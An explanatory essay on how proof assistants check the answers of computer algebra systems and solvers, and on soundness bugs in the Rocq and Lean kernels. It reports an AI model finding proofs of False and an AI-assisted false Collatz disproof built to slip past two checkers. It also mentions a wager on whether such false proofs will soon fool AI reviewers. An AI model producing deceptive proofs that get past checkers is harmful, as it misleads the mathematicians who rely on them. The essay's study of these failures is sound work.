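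Showing that a number is prime takes more. The proof assistant HOL Light uses Pocklington's theorem, which can be applied to 641 using three facts. The first is that 640 = 128 × 5. The second is that 3⁶⁴⁰ leaves the remainder 1 on division by 641. The third is that 3³²⁰ leaves the remainder 640, and 640 − 1 = 639 has no factor in common with 641 except 1. By the theorem, every prime factor of 641 is one more than a multiple of 128, and so is at least 129. If 641 were composite, it would have a prime factor below 26, so it is prime.

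HOL Light gets its factorizations from PARI. A wrong factorization would only make the proof fail, so it doesn't matter here that PARI once gave −2,051,114,900,000 for a determinant equal to 1.

### The skeptic's approach

In the early 1990s, John Harrison and Laurent Théry connected Maple to HOL, an older relative of HOL Light, so that HOL could send problems to Maple. In *Reasoning about the reals* (1993), they wrote that computer algebra systems are powerful but their results are sometimes "downright incorrect", while proof assistants are reliable but much weaker at calculation. Harrison's *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems* (1994) lists three things HOL could do with Maple's answers: accept them, accept them but label every theorem that depends on them, or check them, which requires no trust in Maple. Harrison and Théry chose to check the answers. They described the method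 in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple* (1998), and it became known as the skeptic's approach.

In one example, HOL needed the integral of sin³u from 0 to t. Maple's answer was

−⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔.

Differentiating is much easier than integrating, so HOL differentiated this formula to see whether it would get sin³t back. It got

−⅓(2 sin t cos²t − sin³t) + ⅔ sin t,

which neither HOL nor Maple could simplify to sin³t. HOL then wrote x for sin t and y for cos t, subtracted x³, and asked Maple to factor the difference. Maple returned −⅔x(x² + y² − 1). HOL could confirm this by multiplying out, and the last factor is zero because sin²t + cos²t = 1. Maple had supplied both the integral and the factorization, and HOL had taken neither on trust.

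Checking an antiderivative by differentiating it is safe only if the check covers every point of the interval. SymPy's negative area came from F(x) = −1/(1 + e^(−1/x)), which has the right derivative everywhere except at x = 0, where it jumps. A program that differentiates the formula and compares the result with the original function will accept F, and therefore the area of −0.46. In a proof assistant, getting from an antiderivative to an area requires a theorem, and the usual version applies only if F has the right derivative at every point from −1 to 1. F has no derivative at 0, so the proof fails.

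Both large commercial systems made mistakes with simple integrals at the time. Harrison reports that Maple gave 0 instead of 1 for the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1, and that Mathematica gave 0 for the integral of 1/√(x²), which is infinite.

### Writing 1 as a combination of equations

If a program says that some equations have no common solution, there is nothing to substitute back into them. A different kind of certificate works here. Take the equations x = 0 and xy = 1, and write them as expressions that ought to be zero, x and 1 − xy. Then

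1 = y · x + 1 · (1 − xy).

If both expressions were zero for some x and y, the right-hand side would be zero, so 1 would equal 0. To check the certificate, a program only has to expand the brackets.

Hilbert's Nullstellensatz guarantees that a combination like this exists whenever polynomial equations have no common complex solution. Computer algebra systems find the multipliers (here y and 1) by rewriting the equations as a Gröbner basis, which makes such questions easier to answer.

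This test could have caught an error in Mathematica 4.2 that *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) includes among its examples of software failures. When asked for the smallest x satisfying both x = 1 and x = 2, the program returned 2. When asked for the largest, it reported that the problem was unbounded. The identity (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1 proves that no x satisfies both equations.

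Real numbers need something extra. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, but it has complex ones, so no multiple of x² + 1 equals 1. A certificate for real numbers can also use the fact that squares are never negative. Harrison's 2013 talk gives the example

23x² + 6xy + 3y² − 20x + 5 = 5(2x − 1)² + 3(x + y)²,

which proves that the left-hand side is never negative. Finding the two squares takes some skill, but checking them is school algebra.

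### An error in LEDA and certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it returns a certificate with every answer. They argue that for complex tasks only certifying algorithms are good enough. The certificates protect users from faults in the algorithm itself as well as mistakes in programming it.

As a simple example, suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2. Checking that 2 divides both numbers doesn't show that it is the greatest common divisor, because 1 divides both too. But suppose the program also returns −9 and 47. Since −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2, any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide 2, so no common divisor is larger than 2. The standard algorithm needs only a small change to produce the two extra numbers.

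Mehlhorn and Näher, two of the paper's four authors, decided to build software this way because of an error in LEDA, a library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decided whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. Its developers had tried it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed. The algorithm was correct and well known, but its implementation had a bug that took them some days to find.

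The program already returned a drawing when it found a graph planar. The mistake was in its "not planar" answer, which came without evidence. Since 1994 LEDA has also justified that answer by identifying one of two small graphs inside the large one, possibly with extra nodes along the edges. One of the two has five nodes, each joined to all the others.

It is easy to show that this small graph isn't planar. By Euler's formula, a connected drawing without crossings satisfies nodes + regions = edges + 2, counting the outside as a region. Such a drawing with five nodes and ten edges would need seven regions. Each region has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two regions, so ten edges allow at most six regions.

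Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains one of the two small graphs. The programmers need this theorem to be sure that a certificate always exists, but a user who receives a certificate can ignore the theorem. The first certifying version took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, and the developers needed several more years to make it as fast as the original.

### Apéry's proof

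The number ζ(3) is the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, or about 1.2020569. Roger Apéry announced a proof that it is irrational in a 1978 lecture. Most of the audience was sceptical, partly because he stated several facts without proving them. Three mathematicians, with help from a fourth, needed two months to verify the argument.

Apéry used two sequences of fractions. The first, a, starts 1, 5, 73, and the second, b, starts 0, 6, 351/4. The ratio b/a approaches ζ(3) very quickly. It is 6/5 = 1.2 at the second step and 1.2020548 at the third.

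Suppose that ζ(3) were a fraction, and let L be the smallest number divisible by everything from 1 to n. Then for large n the quantity

2L³(aₙζ(3) − bₙ)

would be a whole number, because the factor 2L³ clears all the denominators. It is also positive. But the difference in brackets shrinks at least as fast as 1/33ⁿ, while L³ grows only like 20ⁿ, so the quantity eventually falls below 1. No positive whole number does that, so ζ(3) is irrational.

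The rate of shrinking comes from one of the facts Apéry stated without proof, that both sequences satisfy the rule

(n + 2)³yₙ₊₂ − (17n² + 51n + 39)(2n + 3)yₙ₊₁ + (n + 1)³yₙ = 0.

At n = 0 the rule becomes 8y₂ − 117y₁ + y₀ = 0. The first sequence gives 584 − 585 + 1 = 0, and the second gives 702 − 702 + 0 = 0. Checking more terms would make the rule more believable but wouldn't prove it for every n.

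### What Maple supplied and what Coq checked

*A Computer-Algebra-Based Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (Chyzak, Mahboubi and colleagues, 2014) takes this rule and the others leading to it from Maple and proves them in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

Maple's packages represent a sequence by recurrences, which are rules relating each term to its neighbours. They started from simple sequences and built a and b by adding, multiplying and summing, with new recurrences at each stage. Summing is the hard part, and the method for it is called creative telescoping. A small example is the fact that the nth row of Pascal's triangle adds up to 2ⁿ. Write C(n, k) for the entry in row n and position k. Then

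C(n + 1, k) − 2C(n, k) = C(n, k − 1) − C(n, k).

When the right-hand sides are added up over all k, each entry appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. Each row therefore adds up to twice the row before. (The 2014 paper prints this identity with the opposite sign on the right. The slip is easy to miss, because the total is zero either way.)

The identity is the certificate, because Coq can check it by algebra and then carry out the summation without anyone knowing how Maple found it. Maple's script printed its recurrences in Coq's notation, and the team proved each sequence's recurrence from those of the sequences it was built from. The first recurrence they obtained for b was more than 8,000 lines long, much longer than Apéry's. They used it, with the first four values of b, to prove Apéry's. Maple could confirm the long recurrence in under two seconds, while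 Coq took about four minutes, down from nearly an hour before the team improved its routine for fractions.

### The conditions that the algebra left out

Maple's recurrences contain fractions, and some of the denominators can be zero. One rule for Pascal's triangle is

C(n + 1, k) = (n + 1)/(n + 1 − k) × C(n, k),

which makes no sense at k = n + 1. Chyzak and colleagues show how rules like this "almost prove" that each entry is the sum of the two above it. The algebra works out perfectly, but it divides by n − k and by k + 1, so it proves nothing about k = n or k = −1. The fact happens to be true there as well. In a long sum, though, a single bad term could make the total wrong.

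The team therefore added conditions to the recurrences by hand. For the sum that defines a, the telescoping identity was available only for k below n, so they handled the term at k = n separately. Coq, like Lean, gives division by zero a conventional value, and they checked that the affected terms cancelled regardless of that value.

They found the right conditions by trial and error, and admit that they didn't understand why these were enough. Their experience was evidence against the common belief among computer algebra specialists that such checking could be automated. Adams and colleagues (2001) had approached the same problem from the computer algebra side, with a system that called a theorem prover to check the conditions its users had left implicit.

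### The missing bound and the final theorem

The 2014 proof was incomplete because it assumed a bound on the growth of L, namely that L is eventually below K·rⁿ for some constants K and r with r³ less than 33. Nobody doubted the bound, since it follows from the prime number theorem and also has elementary proofs. Harrison had already proved the prime number theorem in HOL Light, but that proof was too big to import into Coq. Two members of the team, Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote, later proved the bound in Coq and published the complete version as *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (2019).

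The wording of the final theorem matters as much as the bound. The team defined ζ(3) as the sequence of its partial sums, 1, 9/8, 251/216 and so on, so the theorem has to be that this sequence doesn't approach any fraction. A weaker theorem, that the sequence isn't a single fraction repeated forever, follows from the first two partial sums being different, and Coq would accept a proof of it without any of Maple's algebra.

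Others have since proved the result in Isabelle and, in *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3) in Lean 4* (2025), in Lean.

### Computer algebra and Lean since 2025

*Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the skeptic's approach in Lean. Its tactics send polynomials to SageMath or SymPy, get back the multipliers, and have Lean check the resulting identity. Lean's standard representation of polynomials is better suited to proving general theorems than to fast calculation, so the tactics use a second representation to check the identities.

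To prove that one polynomial is *not* a combination of others, the tactics have to do more. Dividing y² + 1 by x + y and xy − 1, with x as the leading variable, leaves y² + 1 unchanged. That suggests it isn't a combination of the two, but it is:

y(x + y) − (xy − 1) = y² + 1.

A remainder settles the question only if the divisors form a Gröbner basis. Lean therefore has to check that SageMath's output is a Gröbner basis and that it generates the same combinations as the original polynomials.

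AI systems now call computer algebra systems themselves. *MechGeo* (2026) describes an agent that proves theorems in Euclidean geometry. When Lean's tactics can't prove an equation, the agent uses SymPy or Singular to find the multipliers and turns them into a Lean proof. If a theorem seems false, the agent looks for coordinates that give a counterexample, and Lean checks those too. In *Automated Formal Proofs of Combinatorial Identities via Wilf-Zeilberger Guidance and LLMs* (2026), SageMath supplies certificates closely related to those in the ζ(3) proof, and a language model helps write the rest. A model can look for missing conditions by trial and error, as Chyzak's team did, and Lean will reject its bad guesses.

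In all these systems, an error outside Lean wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) explains this for bounds on how often small patterns can occur in a large network. Its certificates are a matrix version of the sums of squares above. Lean reports an error if a certificate is wrong, if someone copies the target incorrectly, or if someone claims a stronger bound than the certificate supports.

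### Logs from SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether some choice of values makes it true. If the answer is yes, those values are the certificate. If the answer is no, the solver has ruled out every choice, perhaps billions of them, and the answer alone gives the user nothing to check. Many solvers therefore log their reasoning.

Suppose the formula requires all of the following:

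1. a or b
2. not a, or b
3. a, or not b
4. not a, or not b

Lines 1 and 2 force b to be true whether a is true or false, so the solver adds the line "b" and notes that it used 1 and 2. Lines 3 and 4 force b to be false, so it adds "not b". These two new lines contradict each other, and the log ends. In LRAT, a common format for logs, each new line lists the earlier lines that justify it, so the checker never has to search. Harrison says that checking such a log can take longer than solving the problem, though usually not much longer.

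SMT solvers extend this to formulas that also contain arithmetic and other mathematics. *Lean-SMT* (2025) presents a tactic that uses an SMT solver to prove goals in Lean.

### The error in cvc5

*A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error that made cvc5, a leading SMT solver, report "no solution" for equations that have one. A team at TBTL found and corrected the error. One of the faulty component's original developers approved the correction, which became part of cvc5 in February 2026. TBTL makes a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The verifier uses cvc5 to check whether any input makes a program misbehave, so a wrong "no solution" can lead it to certify an unsafe program as safe.

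The team reduced the failure to a single equation, 2x + y = 4, in arithmetic modulo a 77-digit prime. It has many solutions, including x = 2 and y = 0. The solver treated 2x + y as a binary number with digits x and y, although the problem didn't restrict x and y to 0 or 1. A two-digit binary number can't exceed 3, so the solver reported a contradiction. The code already tested for this restriction a few lines further down, for another purpose, and the team fixed the error by moving six lines inside that test.

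When cvc5 found the supposed contradiction, it added the polynomial 1 to its list of expressions that must be zero. It did not have to show where the 1 came from. If x and y really are binary digits, then x² − x and y² − y are both zero, and a certificate exists:

12 = (6 + 10y)(x² − x) + (1 + 5x)(y² − y) − (3 + 3x + y + 5xy)(2x + y − 4).

The three expressions can't all be zero at once, since 12 isn't zero modulo the prime. Dividing by 12 gives the usual form, with 1 on the left. For TBTL's equation, only 2x + y − 4 was available, and no multiple of it can equal 1, because every multiple is zero at x = 2 and y = 0. A checker that required a combination of the given equations equal to 1 would have rejected the "no solution" answer without any reasoning about binary digits or how the solver works.

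### Two valid certificates and an unproved circuit

A checked log proves something about the formula the solver received, which may not be the formula the user intended. In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) study this problem in circuits that multiply whole numbers. Programs that verify these circuits turn each gate into a polynomial ("x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x), then show by algebra that the output equals the product of the inputs. Some circuits make the polynomials too large, so one program replaces the difficult part of the circuit with a simpler one and uses a SAT solver to prove that the two versions always give the same output.

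The algebra and the SAT proof then have separate certificates. Both can be valid even if the circuit is faulty, because the program might have translated the circuit into polynomials incorrectly or given the SAT solver the wrong pair of circuits to compare.

Kaufmann and Saccomani closed the gap by having Lean read the circuit file directly, derive the assumptions allowed in the algebraic proof, and combine both certificates into a single theorem about that circuit. They did this for 192 multipliers of 64-bit numbers, and Lean checked each theorem in under seven minutes. In a second method, the SAT solver proves extra equations for use in the algebraic proof, up to 16,997 for one theorem, and Lean also checks that each one holds for the circuit.

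Lean's kernel was too slow for the final calculation, so the calculation was run as compiled code. The proof therefore relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and either may have bugs.

### Answers without a short certificate

McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can be made to produce certificates, in a weak sense, with no significant loss of speed. But their construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct, and someone who has that proof needs certificates much less.

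Useful certificates must be short and easy to check. Harrison and Théry compare this with the complexity class NP, the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof. For example, colouring a map with three colours proves that three are enough. No single colouring can prove that three are not enough, and most computer scientists expect, though nobody has proved, that for some maps this has no short proof at all. Harrison warns that even when a certificate exists, the multipliers for a set of equations can be huge, and that running HOL Light's own simple Gröbner basis program is often quicker than checking what an outside system returns.

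He also puts definite integrals among the hard cases, because many have no antiderivative that a program could write down and differentiate. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk (2007) show that for the integral of e^(−(x−1)²)/√x from zero to infinity, Maple gave about 0.412 from a general formula and about 1.974, the correct value, from numerical integration. In response, they built a small computer algebra system inside HOL Light, where every step comes with a proof, instead of checking Maple's answers afterwards.

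It is also harder for a program to certify that a list of solutions is complete than that each solution is correct. Substituting √3 into x² = 3 confirms that it is a solution, but a program that missed −√3 would pass the same test. Here the factorization x² − 3 = (x − √3)(x + √3) proves that there are no other solutions, because a product is zero only if one of its factors is. A search through a large range of numbers rarely has such a short proof that nothing was missed.

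*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) shows how much work completeness can take. A whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as in 25 = 5² and 27 = 3³. The conjecture says that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. An even powerful number must be divisible by 4, and two numbers that differ by 2 can't both be, so in any counterexample the first and third numbers are odd. Only seven pairs of odd powerful numbers below 10¹⁴ differ by 2, beginning with 25 and 27. The number between these, 26 = 2 × 13, isn't powerful, and the other six pairs are just as easy to rule out.

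A reader could check all seven pairs in an afternoon, but that would not rule out an eighth. The Lean proof therefore divides the range into sections and proves that they cover the whole range and that the list for each section contains every pair in it. The project also banned the compiled code that Kaufmann and Saccomani relied on, so the kernel had to carry out every calculation.

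## An AI search for contradictions in Rocq and Lean

Maple's integrals, a SAT solver's log and a language model's proof are safe to use if a correct kernel checks them. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had an AI model look for errors in the kernels themselves. The model had to get a proof assistant to accept a proof of False, a statement that by definition has no proof.

Accepting a proof of False is the worst way a proof assistant can fail, because it makes every statement provable. When SymPy returned a negative area, the error affected only that integral and others like it. For an example from arithmetic, if someone has proved 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number a gives 0 = a, so all numbers are equal. In Lean and Rocq, deriving a statement from False requires handling each form that a proof of False can take. There are no such forms, so nothing is left to prove.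 Anyone with a proof of False can therefore prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation with one more line each.

Finding such a bug doesn't make already proved theorems false. It casts doubt only on proofs that depend on the faulty step, and most mathematicians never write such a proof.

### Seven proofs of False

Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and the setup from an earlier experiment, described on Lean's discussion forum in February (Stérin, 2026). In that experiment, the model handled 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a small program can run before it stops. About 70% of the model's proofs were shorter than the originals.

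For the new search, experts suggested where errors might be. The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean written in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself.

A search like this suits an AI agent because the proof assistant can check whether an attempt has worked. SymPy's developers received reports from automated tools that were often about known problems or things that weren't really bugs. A proof of False is much harder to dispute when the proof assistant accepts it and lists no extra assumptions.

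### Recursion that never ends

The vulnerability database VulnCheck credits Stérin and the security researcher Jonathan Brossard with finding an error in Rocq's guard checker, the part of the kernel that checks that recursive definitions terminate.

A recursive function calls itself. For example, a function can add m and n by taking 1 from m, adding it to n, and calling itself on the new numbers until m is zero. This always ends because m gets smaller each time. Proofs by induction work the same way in Rocq, with the proof for one number calling the proof for a smaller one.

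Without the requirement that something gets smaller, proving False is easy. *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) defines a function `boom` that takes a number n and returns a proof of False by calling itself on n again. The types match because `boom` is declared to return a proof of False, but the call never finishes, so it never produces one. Tan and Forster had to switch off the guard checker to get Rocq to accept the definition.

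The guard checker can't simply run each function to see whether it stops. It looks for a pattern in the code that guarantees stopping, and the pattern is hard to recognise when functions are defined inside other functions. OSV's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* (2026) describes the mistake. A simplified version uses a function f with two helpers, g and h, defined inside it:

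- f(0) = 0, and f(n) = g(n − 1) for larger n
- g(x) = h(x + 1)
- h(x) = 1 + f(x).

Then f(1) = g(0) = h(1) = 1 + f(1). No whole number is one more than itself, so False follows.

The guard checker should have rejected the call to f inside h, because x is no longer smaller than n by then. It checked whether x changes by examining only the calls that a helper makes to itself. Neither helper calls itself, so the checker treated x as fixed at its starting value, n − 1, and accepted the call. The error was introduced in version 8.20 of Coq, as Rocq was then called, and the developers fixed it about a year and a half later, in Rocq 9.2, in March 2026. The proof of False needed no axioms or unsafe settings, and Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions showed none.

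In a second error credited to Stérin, a recursive function passed itself to another recursive function, which then called it on a value that was not smaller. According to VulnCheck, the guard checker caught such calls when the other function was an ordinary definition, because it unfolded the definition and found the call. The missed call allowed a statement P that means "P is false". If P is true, then it is also false, so P must be false. But that is what P means, so P is also true, which is a contradiction.

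Both errors came from the code that enforces Rocq's rule that recursion has to end, not from the logic that Rocq is based on. The rule is sound, but the code missed some cases.

### Why the scores don't rank the systems

The seven-to-nil score does not by itself show that Lean is more reliable, because it partly reflects what the experts knew about each system's weak points and how much of it they passed on. The tips were not equal across the systems, and a good tip can matter more than the quality of the code. Telling an agent to examine nested recursive functions, for example, saves it from reading thousands of lines of unrelated code. A fairer comparison would give every search the same kind of help and the same computing time, but it would still favour systems whose code resembled something the model knew well.

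The number of proofs is also a poor measure of the number of faults. According to the Rocq 9.2 release notes, a single fix by the developer Yann Leray resolved three reports, including the one about helpers that don't call themselves.

The search shows that Rocq's kernel wrongly accepted these seven proofs, and that an AI model could find them with some expert guidance. It provides much less evidence about Lean's kernel, where the model may have looked in the wrong places.

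### The earlier record

Soundness errors are not new. In January 2026, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, published a history of them that covers Isabelle and other systems. In July, he wrote that for all he knew, "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a contradiction in Isabelle that takes three lines. The first line introduces a truth value c without saying which one it is. The second defines a type T whose elements are True and c. The third defines c as the statement "T has two different elements". If c is true, then T contains only True, so c is false. If c is false, then T contains True and False, so c is true. Isabelle had a check against circular definitions, but it traced dependencies only through constants such as c, not through types such as T. Later versions trace both.

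Coq has an unusually thorough public record of critical bugs, meaning bugs that allow a proof of False. The abstract of a talk at SPLASH (2022), a programming conference, puts the average at one a year. *Coq Coq Correct!* had given the same rate in 2020, and Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) repeat it in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, where they blame the way the kernel is built. A fast type checker is complicated, and parts of the code depend on unwritten conditions that a later change can easily break. The kernel had grown to 18,000 lines by 2022, partly because the developers try not to break their users' old proofs. In an earlier talk, Sozeau (2021) said that the reference manual describes the system only partly, and that nobody had worked out in detail how some of its features combine.

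The Coq developers' own list, *critical-bugs.md*, has 55 entries for versions 8.0 (2004) to 8.20 (2024), or almost three a year. This is higher than the average of one proof of False a year but doesn't contradict it, because some of the entries concern memory errors or specially crafted files.

Of the 49 fixed bugs on the list, 19 were in the code that evaluates expressions. Coq had three different programs for evaluation, which has to be fast because some proofs need long calculations. Some of these bugs would not be found by thinking about logic. One of the programs translated Coq's names into names that another programming language allows. It turned the Greek letter α into `__U03b1_`, so it could not distinguish α from something that a user had actually named `__U03b1_`. This was enough to make True and False equal. Another bug confused items in any type with more than 256 basic forms.

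Seven proofs in a single experiment is far above the average of one a year, but the rate was already rising. The release notes for Rocq 9.1, from September 2025, list five inconsistencies fixed since the previous version six months earlier. Four were in the guard checker, although one of these caused a contradiction only if the user assumed an additional axiom. The fifth was in the module system, which organises large developments. Stérin's model was therefore searching a component where several errors had been found in the past year, so its success was less surprising but just as useful.

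### Few bugs or few searchers

A program's list of known bugs can be short because the program has few bugs or because few people have looked for them. Two developers, Gaëtan Gilbert and Pierre-Marie Pédrot, found or helped to find 20 of the 55 entries on Coq's list. If they had worked on something else, the list would be shorter, but Coq would be no safer.

Ordinary use exposes few errors of this kind, because people who write proofs in good faith avoid strange definitions, and developers can only test for problems they have thought of. The Coq list describes many of its bugs as unlikely to be triggered by chance. That is less reassuring when the author is an AI system rather than a mathematician, because the system may make thousands of attempts, including some that no person would try.

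Events since March support the second explanation for Lean's clean record. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Lean's notes for the August version describe five of the repaired faults, including Hulin's, as soundness problems. Unless all five entered the code after March, Stérin's search missed at least one of them.

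VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* describes an error that was still present in Rocq's March release. Rocq sorts types into levels, called universes, and checks them to prevent paradoxes about types that contain themselves. An author can turn this check off inside a module, and it should come back on when the module ends. Rocq showed the check as on again, but the kernel still didn't apply it.

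These results don't show how many errors remain. A search that finds nothing is better evidence that few remain if the same search reliably finds planted errors. Stérin's success with Rocq is only a rough substitute for that test, because the two kernels are different programs and the tips also differed.

### De Moura's case for several kernels

Leonardo de Moura replied to Stérin's experiment the same month. He argued that several separately written kernels protect users better than one, and said that every bug so far in Lean's official kernel had been caught by at least one independent kernel.

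On this view, the three errors in nanoda and lean4lean are less worrying than they look. A user who accepts a proof only when every kernel accepts it is safe from a false proof that exploits a bug in nanoda, as long as the official kernel rejects it. Each additional kernel has bugs of its own, but a false proof has to get past all the kernels. However, a correct proof will be held up if any kernel is too slow or wrongly rejects it. Slides from Lean in June add that when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them must be wrong, so developers know where to look for a bug.

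The project runs the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, to make use of such disagreements. In late November 2026, the leading checkers rejected 97 invalid test proofs and accepted 150 valid ones. Lean's developers especially ask for more proofs that a checker should reject.

Coq's record gives some support to de Moura's argument. Coq comes with a second program, coqchk, that rechecks finished proofs. The list marks 27 of the 55 bugs as not affecting coqchk, mostly because coqchk leaves out the faster evaluation programs. But a second checker helps only where it differs from the first, and several errors in the handling of universes affected the same versions of both programs.

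De Moura's claim about Lean's past bugs has the same weakness. If every kernel had the same bug, comparing their results would not reveal it, and it would probably be missing from the record he relied on. The kernels all implement the same theory, often from the same descriptions, and lean4lean is partly a port of the official kernel, so it can contain the same mistakes.

Another approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. Sozeau and colleagues did this for a type checker covering much of Coq's kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes similar work on parts of Lean's kernel, which exposed a soundness bug that has since been fixed. Such proofs need assumptions, and the one for Coq assumes that every calculation in the theory ends. Rocq depends on the guard checker to ensure this, so the proof took for granted the component in which Stérin's model found contradictions. By June 2025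 Tan and Forster had written a complete version of the guard checker in Rocq but had not yet completed the formal proofs about it.

De Moura's argument is strongest against accidents. Two programmers working separately are unlikely to introduce the same bug, and an honest author is unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs in one proof. But someone trying to get past both kernels can deliberately combine two different bugs, as Ramana Kumar did in July with one in Lean's kernel and another in nanoda.

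## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two proof checkers accepted

On July 25, 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, both accepted it. The proof was invalid, but each program had a different bug that caused it to accept the proof.

The Collatz conjecture is nearly a century old and concerns a simple rule. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then apply the rule again to the result. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1. This can take many steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. Extensive testing has found no exception.

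An exception could take one of two forms. The sequence might enter a loop that doesn't include 1, which anyone could confirm by arithmetic. Or it might grow without limit, which no finite calculation can confirm, so readers would need a proof. A disproof would have been major news, but it wasn't absurd to think that an AI had found one, because language models have become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, as Paulson points out.

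### Three days from publication to repair

Kumar produced the proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. According to de Moura, Kiran Gopinathan cut the file down to a small proof of False on July 28 and reported it as issue 14576 on Lean's bug tracker. False has no valid proof, so the smaller file showed that Kumar had not disproved the conjecture. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out with the fix the same day.

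The bug was real, but Kumar also had a commercial reason to publish. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that he used the false proof in the launch of his company, which relies on a different checker, Candle, that he helped write.

Also according to the essay, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. Its author predicts that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive review by both people and AI, and the other party to the wager disagrees. Length will probably matter a great deal, because a reviewer has a fair chance of spotting a strange definition in a small project but a much smaller chance in the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

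### Two missing checks

The bug in Lean's kernel concerned inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a whole number is either 0 or one more than another whole number. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type. A family tree can be defined this way, as a person together with a list of family trees, one for each child, so "family tree" appears inside "list".

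The kernel handles a nested type by generating an auxiliary type, in this case one for lists of family trees. It then works with the two types together.

Types can also have parameters. Suppose a type called Quantity has a unit as its parameter but stores only a number. A Quantity in metres and a Quantity in seconds then contain the same kind of data, and the unit is just a label. De Moura calls such a parameter a phantom. The auxiliary types that the kernel generated omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked the arguments that the author had supplied for them. It could therefore miss an argument that broke Lean's typing rules, which was enough to make it accept a proof of False. The correction makes the kernel check these arguments too.

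An ordinary proof could not have triggered the bug, because the elaborator checks the same arguments and reports an error. Only a metaprogram, which is code that Lean runs while processing a file, can send a definition to the kernel without going through the elaborator.

Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura calls this "misguided", because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He is right, because Lean's design lets users distrust everything outside the kernel, and they would lose that protection if the kernel needed the elaborator to screen its input.

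Nanoda did check phantom parameters. Its bug was in how it handled projections, expressions that take one component out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a point. A projection includes the name of the structure it applies to, and older versions of nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the official kernel never checked and that the older nanoda checked but wrongly accepted.

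VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* gives a different account, in which Lean's kernel also failed to check the name in a projection. If so, it is hard to see why the proof had to hide the expression from Lean's kernel. Lean's developers added a check of these names soon afterwards, but they describe it as a precaution, so the advisory may have treated two separate repairs as one.

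The advisory lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. If that is correct, the bug was already there in March, and Stérin's search missed it.

### The logic was not at fault

De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in Lean's implementation, not a flaw in its theory. Mathematicians have good evidence that the theory is sound. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when a certain version of set theory is. That version has the standard axioms plus the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are extremely large infinite numbers.

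Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove a closer connection. Any statement of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, has a proof in Lean's logic if and only if it has one in that set theory. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a real disproof in Lean would guarantee that one exists in set theory, and most mathematicians would accept that as settling the question. Kumar's file gives no such guarantee because it breaks the rules of Lean's logic.

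### A coincidence of timing

Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, that became known within days of each other.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that his AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that AI models had only just become strong enough to find the Lean bug, which would explain why the discoveries came close together.

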